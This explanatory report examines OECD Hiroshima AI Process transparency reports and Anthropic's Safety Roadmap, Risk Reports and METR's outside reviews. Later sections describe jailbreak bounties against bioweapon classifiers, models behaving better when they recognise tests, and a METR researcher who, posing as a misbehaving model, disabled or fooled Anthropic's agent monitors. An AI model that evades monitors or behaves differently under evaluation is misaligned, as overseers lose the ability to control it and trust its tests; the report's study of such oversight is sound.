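Review can fall behind reporting. Six months after the Paris summit, nearly half of the nutrition pledges were still pending, so quarterly reports would have arrived before staff had finished reviewing the previous ones. ClinicalTrials.gov posts results before review is finished and shows the open comments beside them, so readers don't have to wait. But people may copy a figure that the sponsor later corrects, usually without its warning note. An operator that publishes this early should keep every version with its date, so that a reader who finds 1.02 grams in an old news story can see that the bakery changed it to 1.12 a month later.

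## AI company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process

Since February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a public tracker where AI companies describe how they manage the risks of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have submitted reports. The OECD checks that each report is complete and then publishes it in full.

The tracker grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 countries launched at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tried out a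 reporting form that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

Companies also helped design the form. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 organisations on the task force that advised on it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

An organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It doesn't have to be a large developer. The first participants included a preparatory school in South Korea and a small German consultancy.

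### Thirty-nine questions and a tick box

The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | One thing it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
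| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it gives information about the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What it does to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy |

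Almost all the questions accept free text of any length. According to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the form takes three to four hours to complete, depending on what information is available and how much internal coordination is needed.

Unlike the nutrition tracker's form, this one has no fields for a baseline, a target or a deadline. Companies instead answer questions such as what steps they take to address risks across the life of an AI system, and they can answer truthfully however few or weak those steps are. The reports therefore describe conduct in general, and even an accurate one may not show whether a company has kept a particular promise.

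At the end of the form, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that, to the best of its knowledge, its information is accurate and truthful at the time of submission. The downloadable version has no space for a signatory's name, so the attestation comes from the organisation as a whole. The UK's payment forms, by contrast, needed a senior official's approval.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD sets out its procedure in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Its Secretariat checks that:

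- the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has answered all the questions;
- its supporting materials, such as links, are accessible.

The FAQ also states that the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". *Browse Reports*, the OECD's page of published reports, adds that the OECD doesn't screen or redact content before publication and that each organisation is solely responsible for what it submits.

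Under these rules, every published report should have an item completeness of 100%, so the figure can't help a reader tell a careful report from an empty one. Item completeness depends on what counts as an answer. One question on security has five parts, including how often the organisation reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all five with one sentence that names two sections of the company's website. The question has an answer, but a reader of the form doesn't learn how often the reviews take place or whether the programme exists.

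The link check has a similar weakness. Staff can confirm that a page opens without reading it, so a link to the wrong policy would pass.

The OECD can also request supporting information that it won't publish. This may be its strongest power, because a company could hand over test records it wouldn't put online. But the FAQ doesn't explain when staff would request such information, or what they would do with it if they don't assess substance.

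Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form appear under the "HAIP Brand", which has its own logo. The OECD's *HAIP Brand* page describes the brand as representing a commitment to "transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". According to the FAQ, a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. A customer who sees only the logo could easily miss this, much as a reader can misunderstand the nutrition tracker's "verified" label.

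### Who could discover a false statement?

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand's page on any of four grounds:

- it is not based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the form in over a year;
- it has missed the deadline for an extra submission that the OECD requested between annual reports;
- it has acted out of line with its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

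Staff can establish the first three by checking an address and dates. The fourth requires evidence that they don't collect, and the FAQ doesn't specify who would investigate or what proof would be enough. The wording about knowledge makes it even harder to act on a false answer, because an organisation could reply that it had made an honest mistake.

In practice, somebody outside the OECD would have to notice the problem. Who could notice it depends on the claim, as examples from Anthropic's report and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) show.

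| Claim in the 2025 reports | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and tests, or an addendum with each model release | Anyone who follows its releases |
| The independent labs METR and Apollo ran tests on OpenAI's o1 model | METR and Apollo |
| Over 100 outside testers probed OpenAI's GPT-4o for weaknesses before its launch | The testers, though each may know only part of the group |
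| All Anthropic staff learn about its main safety policy when they join | Current and former staff |
| OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with a "High" capability score | The few employees who see these decisions |

The claims near the top are the easiest to check. METR and Apollo have their own records of the tests, just as a treasury has its own record of the mining royalties it receives. The last claim probably matters most for safety, but the people who could contradict it work for the company and may have signed confidentiality agreements. Even with inside knowledge, they would have to judge whether the safeguards were "sufficient".

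In the deterrence condition, d might be fairly high for claims about published documents but is close to zero for most claims about internal decisions. The penalty, F, is removal from a web page and any resulting embarrassment, which is a small loss for a company whose customers have never heard of the brand.

### What the first reports contained

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. The study was a joint project of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. The researchers also interviewed people who had designed or used the framework and received 110 survey responses.

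About half of the survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The survey team recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and the largest group were researchers. People who answer a survey about AI governance probably know more about it than most, so awareness in the wider AI industry may well be lower.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 or fewer. Microsoft's was the longest, while OpenAI's had 30 pages and Anthropic's had 10, according to the table Bogen and colleagues published with their study. But length is a poor guide to content. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked multiple sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

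Several other organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable". This can be an honest answer, since a consultancy that has never trained a model has nothing to report about its training data. But a developer that doesn't want to answer a question can give the same response, and a completeness check would treat the two alike.

A third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside pages. Some organisations used links to add detail, while others gave them instead of an answer. Bogen and colleagues observed that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which were able to give more detail, sometimes gave less and referred readers to documents on their own websites.

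Most organisations also failed to distinguish clearly between what they already did and what they planned or were trying out. If a company writes that its safety process "includes independent review of high-risk models", it could be describing a panel that has met every month for two years or one that the board approved last week. The attestation doesn't resolve this, because a director could honestly confirm the sentence in either case. Figures would help, but organisations that described safety tests rarely gave results such as error rates.

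The form was part of the problem, because many questions were about whether an organisation did something but not how, and organisations weren't sure whether to write about a particular model or the whole company. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused mainly on models.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. The researchers disclose both facts. These ties could have softened the study's recommendations, but anyone can check its descriptions against the published reports.

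### What the OECD concluded from them

The OECD also analysed the first 19 reports in a blog post, *Shaping trustworthy AI*. It noted that large companies often concentrated on society-wide risks such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations wrote about risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers frequently published documentation on their models, while those that sell to other businesses often shared it privately with clients. Only a few large technology companies had made much use of watermarks and similar tools. A longer OECD analysis in September 2025, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 reports.

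The blog post is useful as a summary of what organisations chose to write, but some of its conclusions go further. For example, it states that transparency about the limitations and risks of AI systems is increasing, but the OECD had only one round of reports, so it had no earlier round for comparison. It also describes secure testing environments as standard, based on answers that nobody had verified. A policymaker who reads only the summary may take these conclusions as the OECD's own findings, even though the OECD takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the organisations' answers.

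### One question, two answers

The form's first question asks how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and OpenAI both published their answers on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic answered in a single sentence, referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs. It said that its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, classifies models by capability. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. OpenAI also described a second system, which uses likelihood and impact to classify risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable, and listed eight areas of concern, from cyberattacks to privacy.

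Both answers satisfy the OECD's check, since Anthropic filled in the field and its website was accessible. But a reader can't tell from them whether the two companies would consider the same risk unacceptable. Anthropic's answer contains no classification, and OpenAI's mentions "defined risk thresholds" but doesn't give them, so a reader doesn't know how likely or harmful something must be before OpenAI calls it unacceptable.

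This doesn't show that OpenAI manages risks better, or even that it discloses more. Anthropic's website may contain everything the question asks for, and linking to it means the company only has to maintain one version of the text. The linked page can also be more up to date than a year-old form.

But the company can change the linked page at any time. Most of Anthropic's answers refer to the hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page. By July 2026, that page mentioned SB 53, a California AI law that the governor signed months after Anthropic filed its report, so the page had changed since the company attested to its answers. A reader who follows a link from the 2025 report to this page sees the later text, and can't tell from the two annual reports what changed between them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies paste the relevant text into the form, even if it already exists elsewhere.

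Both companies answered "yes" to another question, whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. These answers are easy to compare, but almost any AI company could give the same one. It would be more useful to ask how many incident reports each company used in the past year and what it changed as a result.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. According to its announcement (OECD (2026)), the new version is simpler and more structured, and covers newer technology such as AI agents. It distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Organisations can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue when they describe their methods.

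These changes follow several of the suggestions participants made after the first round. Companies were involved in designing version 2.0, as they were with the first version. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed through the informal OECD-led task force that developed it.

The OECD says in its press release that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices". Separating the roles should make the reports more comparable, because a deployer no longer has to explain why questions about model training don't apply to it. But roles don't explain the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers. Both companies develop models and the question applied to both, yet one answered with a link.

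The announcement mentions no change to the checks. In June 2026, after the launch, the OECD's FAQ still had the same three checks, the same grounds for delisting and the same refusal to assess substance. The announcement "invites" annual updates, whereas the FAQ requires them.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version by the launch. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026, the cut-off for inclusion in its next analysis, but organisations could still report later.

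### Who reported in 2026

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 35 new reports. Sixteen came from organisations that had already reported in the first round. The first-round total had reached 25 when the Indian company Infosys filed its report in December 2025. One American organisation's name is blank on the list, and it is assumed to be Google in the table.

| Outcome by 30 November 2026 | Organisations |
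|---|---|
| Renewed (16) | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
| Did not renew (9) | ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake |
| Reported for the first time (19) | Cohere, Criteo, Jus Mundi, Malt, OpenText, RATP and 13 others |

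The renewal rate was therefore 64%. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which may explain the increase. Cohere, from Canada, is the only newcomer widely known for developing large language models. Meta and the French developer Mistral AI served on the first task force, but neither has a report on the list.

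The pledges have so far been a poor guide to who would report. The OECD's announcement includes the legible names of 55 organisations that had pledged, and 20 of them (36%) were on the list six months later. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank were among the 35 that were not. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported but were not among the legible names. Organisations can report at any time, so the other 35 may still do so. But using the "more than 50" pledges to measure participation would have overstated it considerably.

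Many reports were also late under the OECD's rule. Of the 16 renewals, only those from Infosys and Hitachi appeared within 12 months of the previous report. OpenAI's first report remained its most recent on the site for more than 17 months. In an annual tracker with no publication lag, the maximum would be 12.

Some of this delay probably came from the OECD. It published 31 of the new reports on 2 October 2026, and 16 of these list the second quarter of 2026 as their reporting period. If organisations submitted those 16 in that quarter, the OECD took at least three months to publish them. An organisation whose report was due in April 2026 would also have had good reason to wait for a new form that came out at the end of May.

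There is no sign that the OECD has enforced the annual rule. By 30 November, the reports of all nine organisations that did not renew were more than a year old, which is a ground for delisting, but they were still on the public list. Delisting applies to the separate page for the HAIP Brand, so an old report on the public list doesn't prove that the organisation has kept the brand. The list of reports has no column showing whether an organisation is up to date.

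The OECD is right to keep the old reports, as the nutrition tracker does with old pledges, but it could add a label such as "update overdue since April 2026". It already has the dates it needs, so it wouldn't have to judge the substance of any answer.

### The case for a light check

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Many said the process had helped inside the company. To answer the questions, staff from different departments had to agree on what the company did and who was responsible for it.

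A company can get this benefit even if nobody outside reads the report. Suppose its security and product teams discover, while filling in the form, that each thought the other was responsible for reporting incidents. They can fix the problem that week, and an accuracy check by the OECD would not add to that benefit.

Stronger checks would also make reporting more work for companies. Several Japanese companies already found it difficult to coordinate their answers across departments, and an audit would require them to collect evidence as well. At a meeting after the interviews, the researchers presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part, and that external audits might work better outside the framework.

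The interviews are weak evidence of how large the internal benefits are. Most interviewees had written their company's report, so they had a reason to think the work worthwhile. Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese, and Anthropic was among the eight organisations that the researchers could not interview. No one measured what companies changed as a result of reporting.

The participation figures also only partly support the argument. The number of reports rose from 25 to 35 under the light check, and some of the newcomers might have stayed away if they had faced an audit. But even with the light check, Amazon and SoftBank had not renewed by November, and Meta had not reported at all. The work of filling in the form can hardly have deterred companies of that size.

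Critics object that the public learns too little. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Their study examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes unlisted companies, and the study didn't test the OECD reports. Its results still suggest that open questions can miss risks, because a company that chooses which risks to discuss can omit an awkward one and still give a complete answer. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, plus others that depend on their sector and role.

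The same researchers see a hopeful precedent in climate reporting. Companies first published emissions in inconsistent formats, then a common framework made the reports easier to compare, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. After the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite. On this view, a light voluntary system is worth having as a first stage. But the 8% cut followed a legal requirement, so it is weak evidence of what voluntary reports would have achieved alone.

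Some improvements would add little work to the check. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations should state whether anyone has independently audited any part of their report, who did so, when, and what they found. The OECD would need only a few more fields, and small organisations could answer "no audit" in a minute. The answers would still be self-reports, but a false one would be much riskier than most claims companies make now, because the named auditor could publicly deny having done the work.

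## Anthropic's public safety goals and outside review of its risk reports

Anthropic's report to the OECD refers readers to the company's website for most answers. The website also has a much more specific self-report, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates and logs what became of them. Anthropic grades its own progress on the Roadmap. It also publishes Risk Reports, long documents that assess how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. Outsiders have reviewed parts of these reports.

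Both documents belong to the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that Anthropic first adopted in September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July and still current in mid-November, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. It calls the Roadmap's contents "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which the company will openly grade itself.

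### Twelve log entries

The public version of the Roadmap has redactions, but all full-time employees can read the whole text. Anthropic also keeps an archive of earlier goals, so readers can compare old wording with new. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic made 12 entries in the log:

| Date | What Anthropic recorded | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | It had chosen and begun two "moonshot" security projects | Completed |
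| 2 April | Staff had sent leadership a report on data retention | Completed |
| 5 May | It would not set a new goal on data retention | Retired |
| 5 May | The deadline for the first phase of the moonshot projects moved from 15 May to 30 September | Postponed |
| 8 July | A policy document it had published fulfilled its goal of a roadmap for policymakers | Completed |
| 10 July | The deadline for updating Claude's public constitution would run from a different event | Reworded |
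| 29 July | The page had given the wrong September date for the moonshot projects | Reworded (typo) |
| 19 October | It had "broadly achieved" the first phase of the moonshot projects | Completed, with gaps |
| 19 October | The general security goal now included data centres and platform security | Added |
| 19 October | Its automated attacks on its own safeguards had outdone those of outside testers | Completed early |
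| 19 October | It was ending its goal on Claude's constitution | Retired |
| 19 October | It would publish two policy documents by mid-January 2027 | Added |

Anthropic reports a completed goal in five entries and a missed goal in none. This is partly because it moved the May deadline ten days before it arrived and gave the retired constitution goal no grade. Anthropic also doesn't update the log on a fixed schedule. The September deadline for the moonshot projects passed without an entry, and readers learned the outcome 19 days later.

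Some entries show Anthropic keeping small promises. In April it promised to announce, within six weeks of 29 March, either a new goal on data retention or a decision not to set one. It announced the decision on 5 May, five days before the deadline.

### The security projects that took until autumn

The moonshot projects explore unusually strong protection against attackers such as foreign states. Staff on one project tested what it would take to do AI research in a highly secure environment cut off from outside networks. The other project, at first called "provable inference", aimed to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering.

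When Anthropic postponed the deadline in May, it said it wanted to use the same resources for more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to bring greater benefits. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

By October, staff had built prototype environments for the first project and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. They had also listed the controls that would be needed and begun to introduce them, but had not focused on comparable physical security, "in favor of other work". For the second project, they had built a prototype that checks the outputs of models in use. They had also begun to sign all internal token traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process), which revealed one rare, harmless glitch.

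Anthropic writes that it "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves unclear whether anything was missing. It also renamed the second project "inference verification", because the old name suggested only one of several methods that could provide the assurance it wanted. This explanation is reasonable, but a broader name also makes it easier to claim success later.

### A test against human attackers

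Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's red-teaming goal, due on 1 January 2027, was to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties for getting past classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. It later compared the submissions with the results of its automated system for the same task. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

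Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 pairs are not independent, because the same eight questions recur, but the system won at least two of the three contests on every question and never lost one. If each question were a coin toss, the chance of winning all eight would be 1 in 256.

A biased comparison is harder to rule out. The log omits who scored the attacks and whether the system's developers had already seen the human submissions. The best submission on each question is also a narrower standard than all the participants' findings combined. Anthropic judged that its own findings were more substantial in aggregate, but readers can't verify this. The company plans to publish more detail, which could answer some of these questions. The test covered only biological weapons, so it is weak evidence about other safeguards.

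### The alignment goal that got no grade

Claude's constitution is the public document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. The goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution" had several parts, and Anthropic described what had happened to each when it retired the goal in October:

- It had kept the constitution public and up to date.
- Its automated tests measured how well models followed the constitution, and it published the results for every model it assessed.
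- Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, had become an important part of its assessments.
- It had tested its arguments for alignment on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but less extensively than it had intended.
- It had checked a sample of training data against the constitution, found nothing that other reviews had missed, and stopped doing so routinely.

An outside grader might have marked this goal "partly achieved". Anthropic instead ended it "in its current form" while it reflects on which alignment goals would be most effective. The Roadmap therefore has no dated alignment goal, although alignment is one of its four main areas. Later, the same page still lists "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the goals the company expects to have met by the time its systems can automate research.

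One promise remains, in its July wording. Anthropic originally planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. If the company changed the text on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the old deadline would be 30 May, before the deployment, and the new one would be 30 August. The log lists this rewording as a clarification, though it allows the public text to stay out of date for longer.

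### What an outsider can check

| Claim or goal | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has published a roadmap for policymakers | Anyone who reads it |
| The public constitution is up to date | Anyone can see the text, but only staff know which text a model was trained on |
| Leadership received a data retention report on 29 March | Staff who know of the report |
| The automated system won 23 of 24 contests | Staff, and to a small extent bounty participants, who know their own submissions |
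| The new prototype checks that outputs come from particular weights | Staff with access to it |

Anthropic (2026), the document for policymakers, sets out duties that governments should impose on AI developers and investments to make society more resilient. Readers can judge whether that amounts to a roadmap. The two new policy goals will be just as easy to check. One is to publish a proposal on how governments could influence the pace of AI development, though Anthropic can also meet it by explaining why it decided against one.

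Outsiders can therefore check the documents far more easily than the security work. The largest remaining goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Even people who knew the exact result could disagree about whether it was a strong majority.

### What goes into a Risk Report

A Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence, its protections and the remaining risk. It must also explain changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed.

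The reports also help readers track commitments, because Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the protections a report describes or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. The August 2026 report contained several awkward disclosures. One was the source of TNW's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Another concerned AI agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

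A report is due every three to six months, and its information can be up to 30 days old on publication. If reports come six months apart with a one-month lag, the earlier formula gives the newest published assessment an average age of four months and a maximum of seven. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days earlier, the maximum allowed.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It has 30 days to publish one for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant.

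Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. Since a policy update in July, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The update also reduced the number of staff entitled to the unredacted report. Previously, this included everyone with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest of that group gets a version with minimal redactions. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

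### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the officer responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company) can decide that a report meets this definition.

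A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. In October, Anthropic thought its systems might reach this kind of ability as soon as early 2027, which implies that none had done so yet. The reviews published so far therefore seem to have been voluntary.

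Changes to this threshold also change when review becomes compulsory. The July update specified that the second condition isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose the "effective scale" of AI systems, which combines computing power with more efficient methods, has been growing ninefold a year. It would now grow only threefold without AI tools, but they keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because ninefold growth would take two years at the slower rate. Under the July wording this doesn't cross the threshold, since overall progress hasn't accelerated. The new wording makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, which is what Anthropic wants the threshold to do. But an outside check may be just as useful when AI tools do half the work of research and the pace of progress is steady.

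Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a public or private review at any time. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. Anthropic did include a review of the report by Claude, but because Claude is Anthropic's own model, the review is not independent, even where it is critical. According to TNW, Claude rated one redacted incident as important and concluded that the company could publish it in some form.

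### How reviewers are chosen and what they see

Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Trust must approve its choice. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

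These rules address some of the conflict of interest that undermined pollution audits in Gujarat, but the reform there went further and stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. The selection rules don't cover who pays the reviewer.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, redacted only where the law or the protection of legal rights requires. Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and expects to spend some time answering their questions. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how the company could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions, including whether these hide anything material to a disagreement. They can publish anything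 except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

Under the policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete report but have no right to inspect the records behind it. A reviewer might notice that a false number in a table looked odd, but would have to ask Anthropic for the data to check it.

### The reviews so far

METR, the independent lab that tested OpenAI's o1, published the first review in October 2025, before the present policy existed. It examined a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model might deliberately undermine the company's work or safety measures. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts, received further private evidence in writing and conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic (2025) edited the report in response to reviews. Anthropic says METR's questions also exposed internal miscommunication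 about whether training might discourage a model from revealing harmful plans in its written reasoning, and that the exchange sped up some changes in practice. A reviewer who checked only the finished report would probably have missed the miscommunication.

METR's second review, published in March 2026, covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, so it suspected they had missed more. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already used the model for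 weeks without a major incident.

The third review, in May, covered one section of the first Risk Report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how its staff used them. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

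METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone. The summary "METR agrees the risk is very low" would therefore omit that the report had failed to show this. A completeness check would have done little to catch the problem, since the section contained an argument, survey results and a conclusion.

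Anthropic responded to both 2026 reviews by preparing revisions. METR reviewed the expected changes too, and published both versions of each review with an appendix on the differences. It recommends the originals, which assess what Anthropic first wrote. This is good practice, because a revised report and a milder review would, on their own, hide how many problems the first draft had. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

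SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has also published an assessment of one of the Risk Reports. METR's three reviews all concern reports from before August. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studies risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through METR's own assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, so it shouldn't count as another review of an Anthropic report.

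### Nobody outside grades the Roadmap

METR's reviews examined arguments about risk and did not test whether the prototype for inference verification works or whether the red-teaming comparison was fair. A full review could cover these questions, because each Risk Report has to discuss changes to the Roadmap, but the policy doesn't require reviewers to grade the goals. In Anthropic's February report, the section on Roadmap progress and past decisions begins on the same page as the appendices, so it is at most a page long. The Roadmap had only recently begun, so there was little to report.

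Anthropic has also promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic keeps a Roadmap and posts updates without examining whether the company's grades are right. No outside body is currently responsible for verifying those grades, and the most plausible check is an employee who knows a grade is wrong and speaks up.

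### The promise of embedded evaluators

A reviewer who works inside the company could have better access to the facts. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

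METR had already tried something similar. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. METR added that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find such an attack very hard. A reviewer who only read a description of the monitors could hardly have discovered these weaknesses.

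Anthropic's main follow-up so far is another promise, a goal added in October to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who funds them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Anthropic describes the evaluators' access as deeper than outsiders normally get, but the Roadmap doesn't name them, give a start date or state which records they may open. OpenAI has pledged to match Anthropic, so its pledge can't be any more specific.

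How much embedding adds will depend on these details. In the deterrence condition, an evaluator who can choose which records to open raises d, the chance of detecting a false statement, even for claims about internal decisions. One who sees only what the company selects raises d much less. An evaluator who shares an office with the staff may also become reluctant to embarrass them, and a company that can end the arrangement at will has some power over what the evaluator publishes.

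### Honest updates and movable targets

A serious argument for flexible goals is that a company that must keep every promise to the letter will promise only what it is sure to achieve. With more freedom, it can set ambitious goals and admit when they were the wrong ones. Anthropic also hopes that public goals will push different departments to cooperate on work they would otherwise put off. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow in practice. It welcomes the transparency of the Roadmap and Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

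The log partly supports this argument, since Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had neglected physical security in one project and had tested its alignment arguments less than planned. The Risk Reports are stronger evidence. thezvi was sceptical of them at first but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company could have withheld, some of it alarming.

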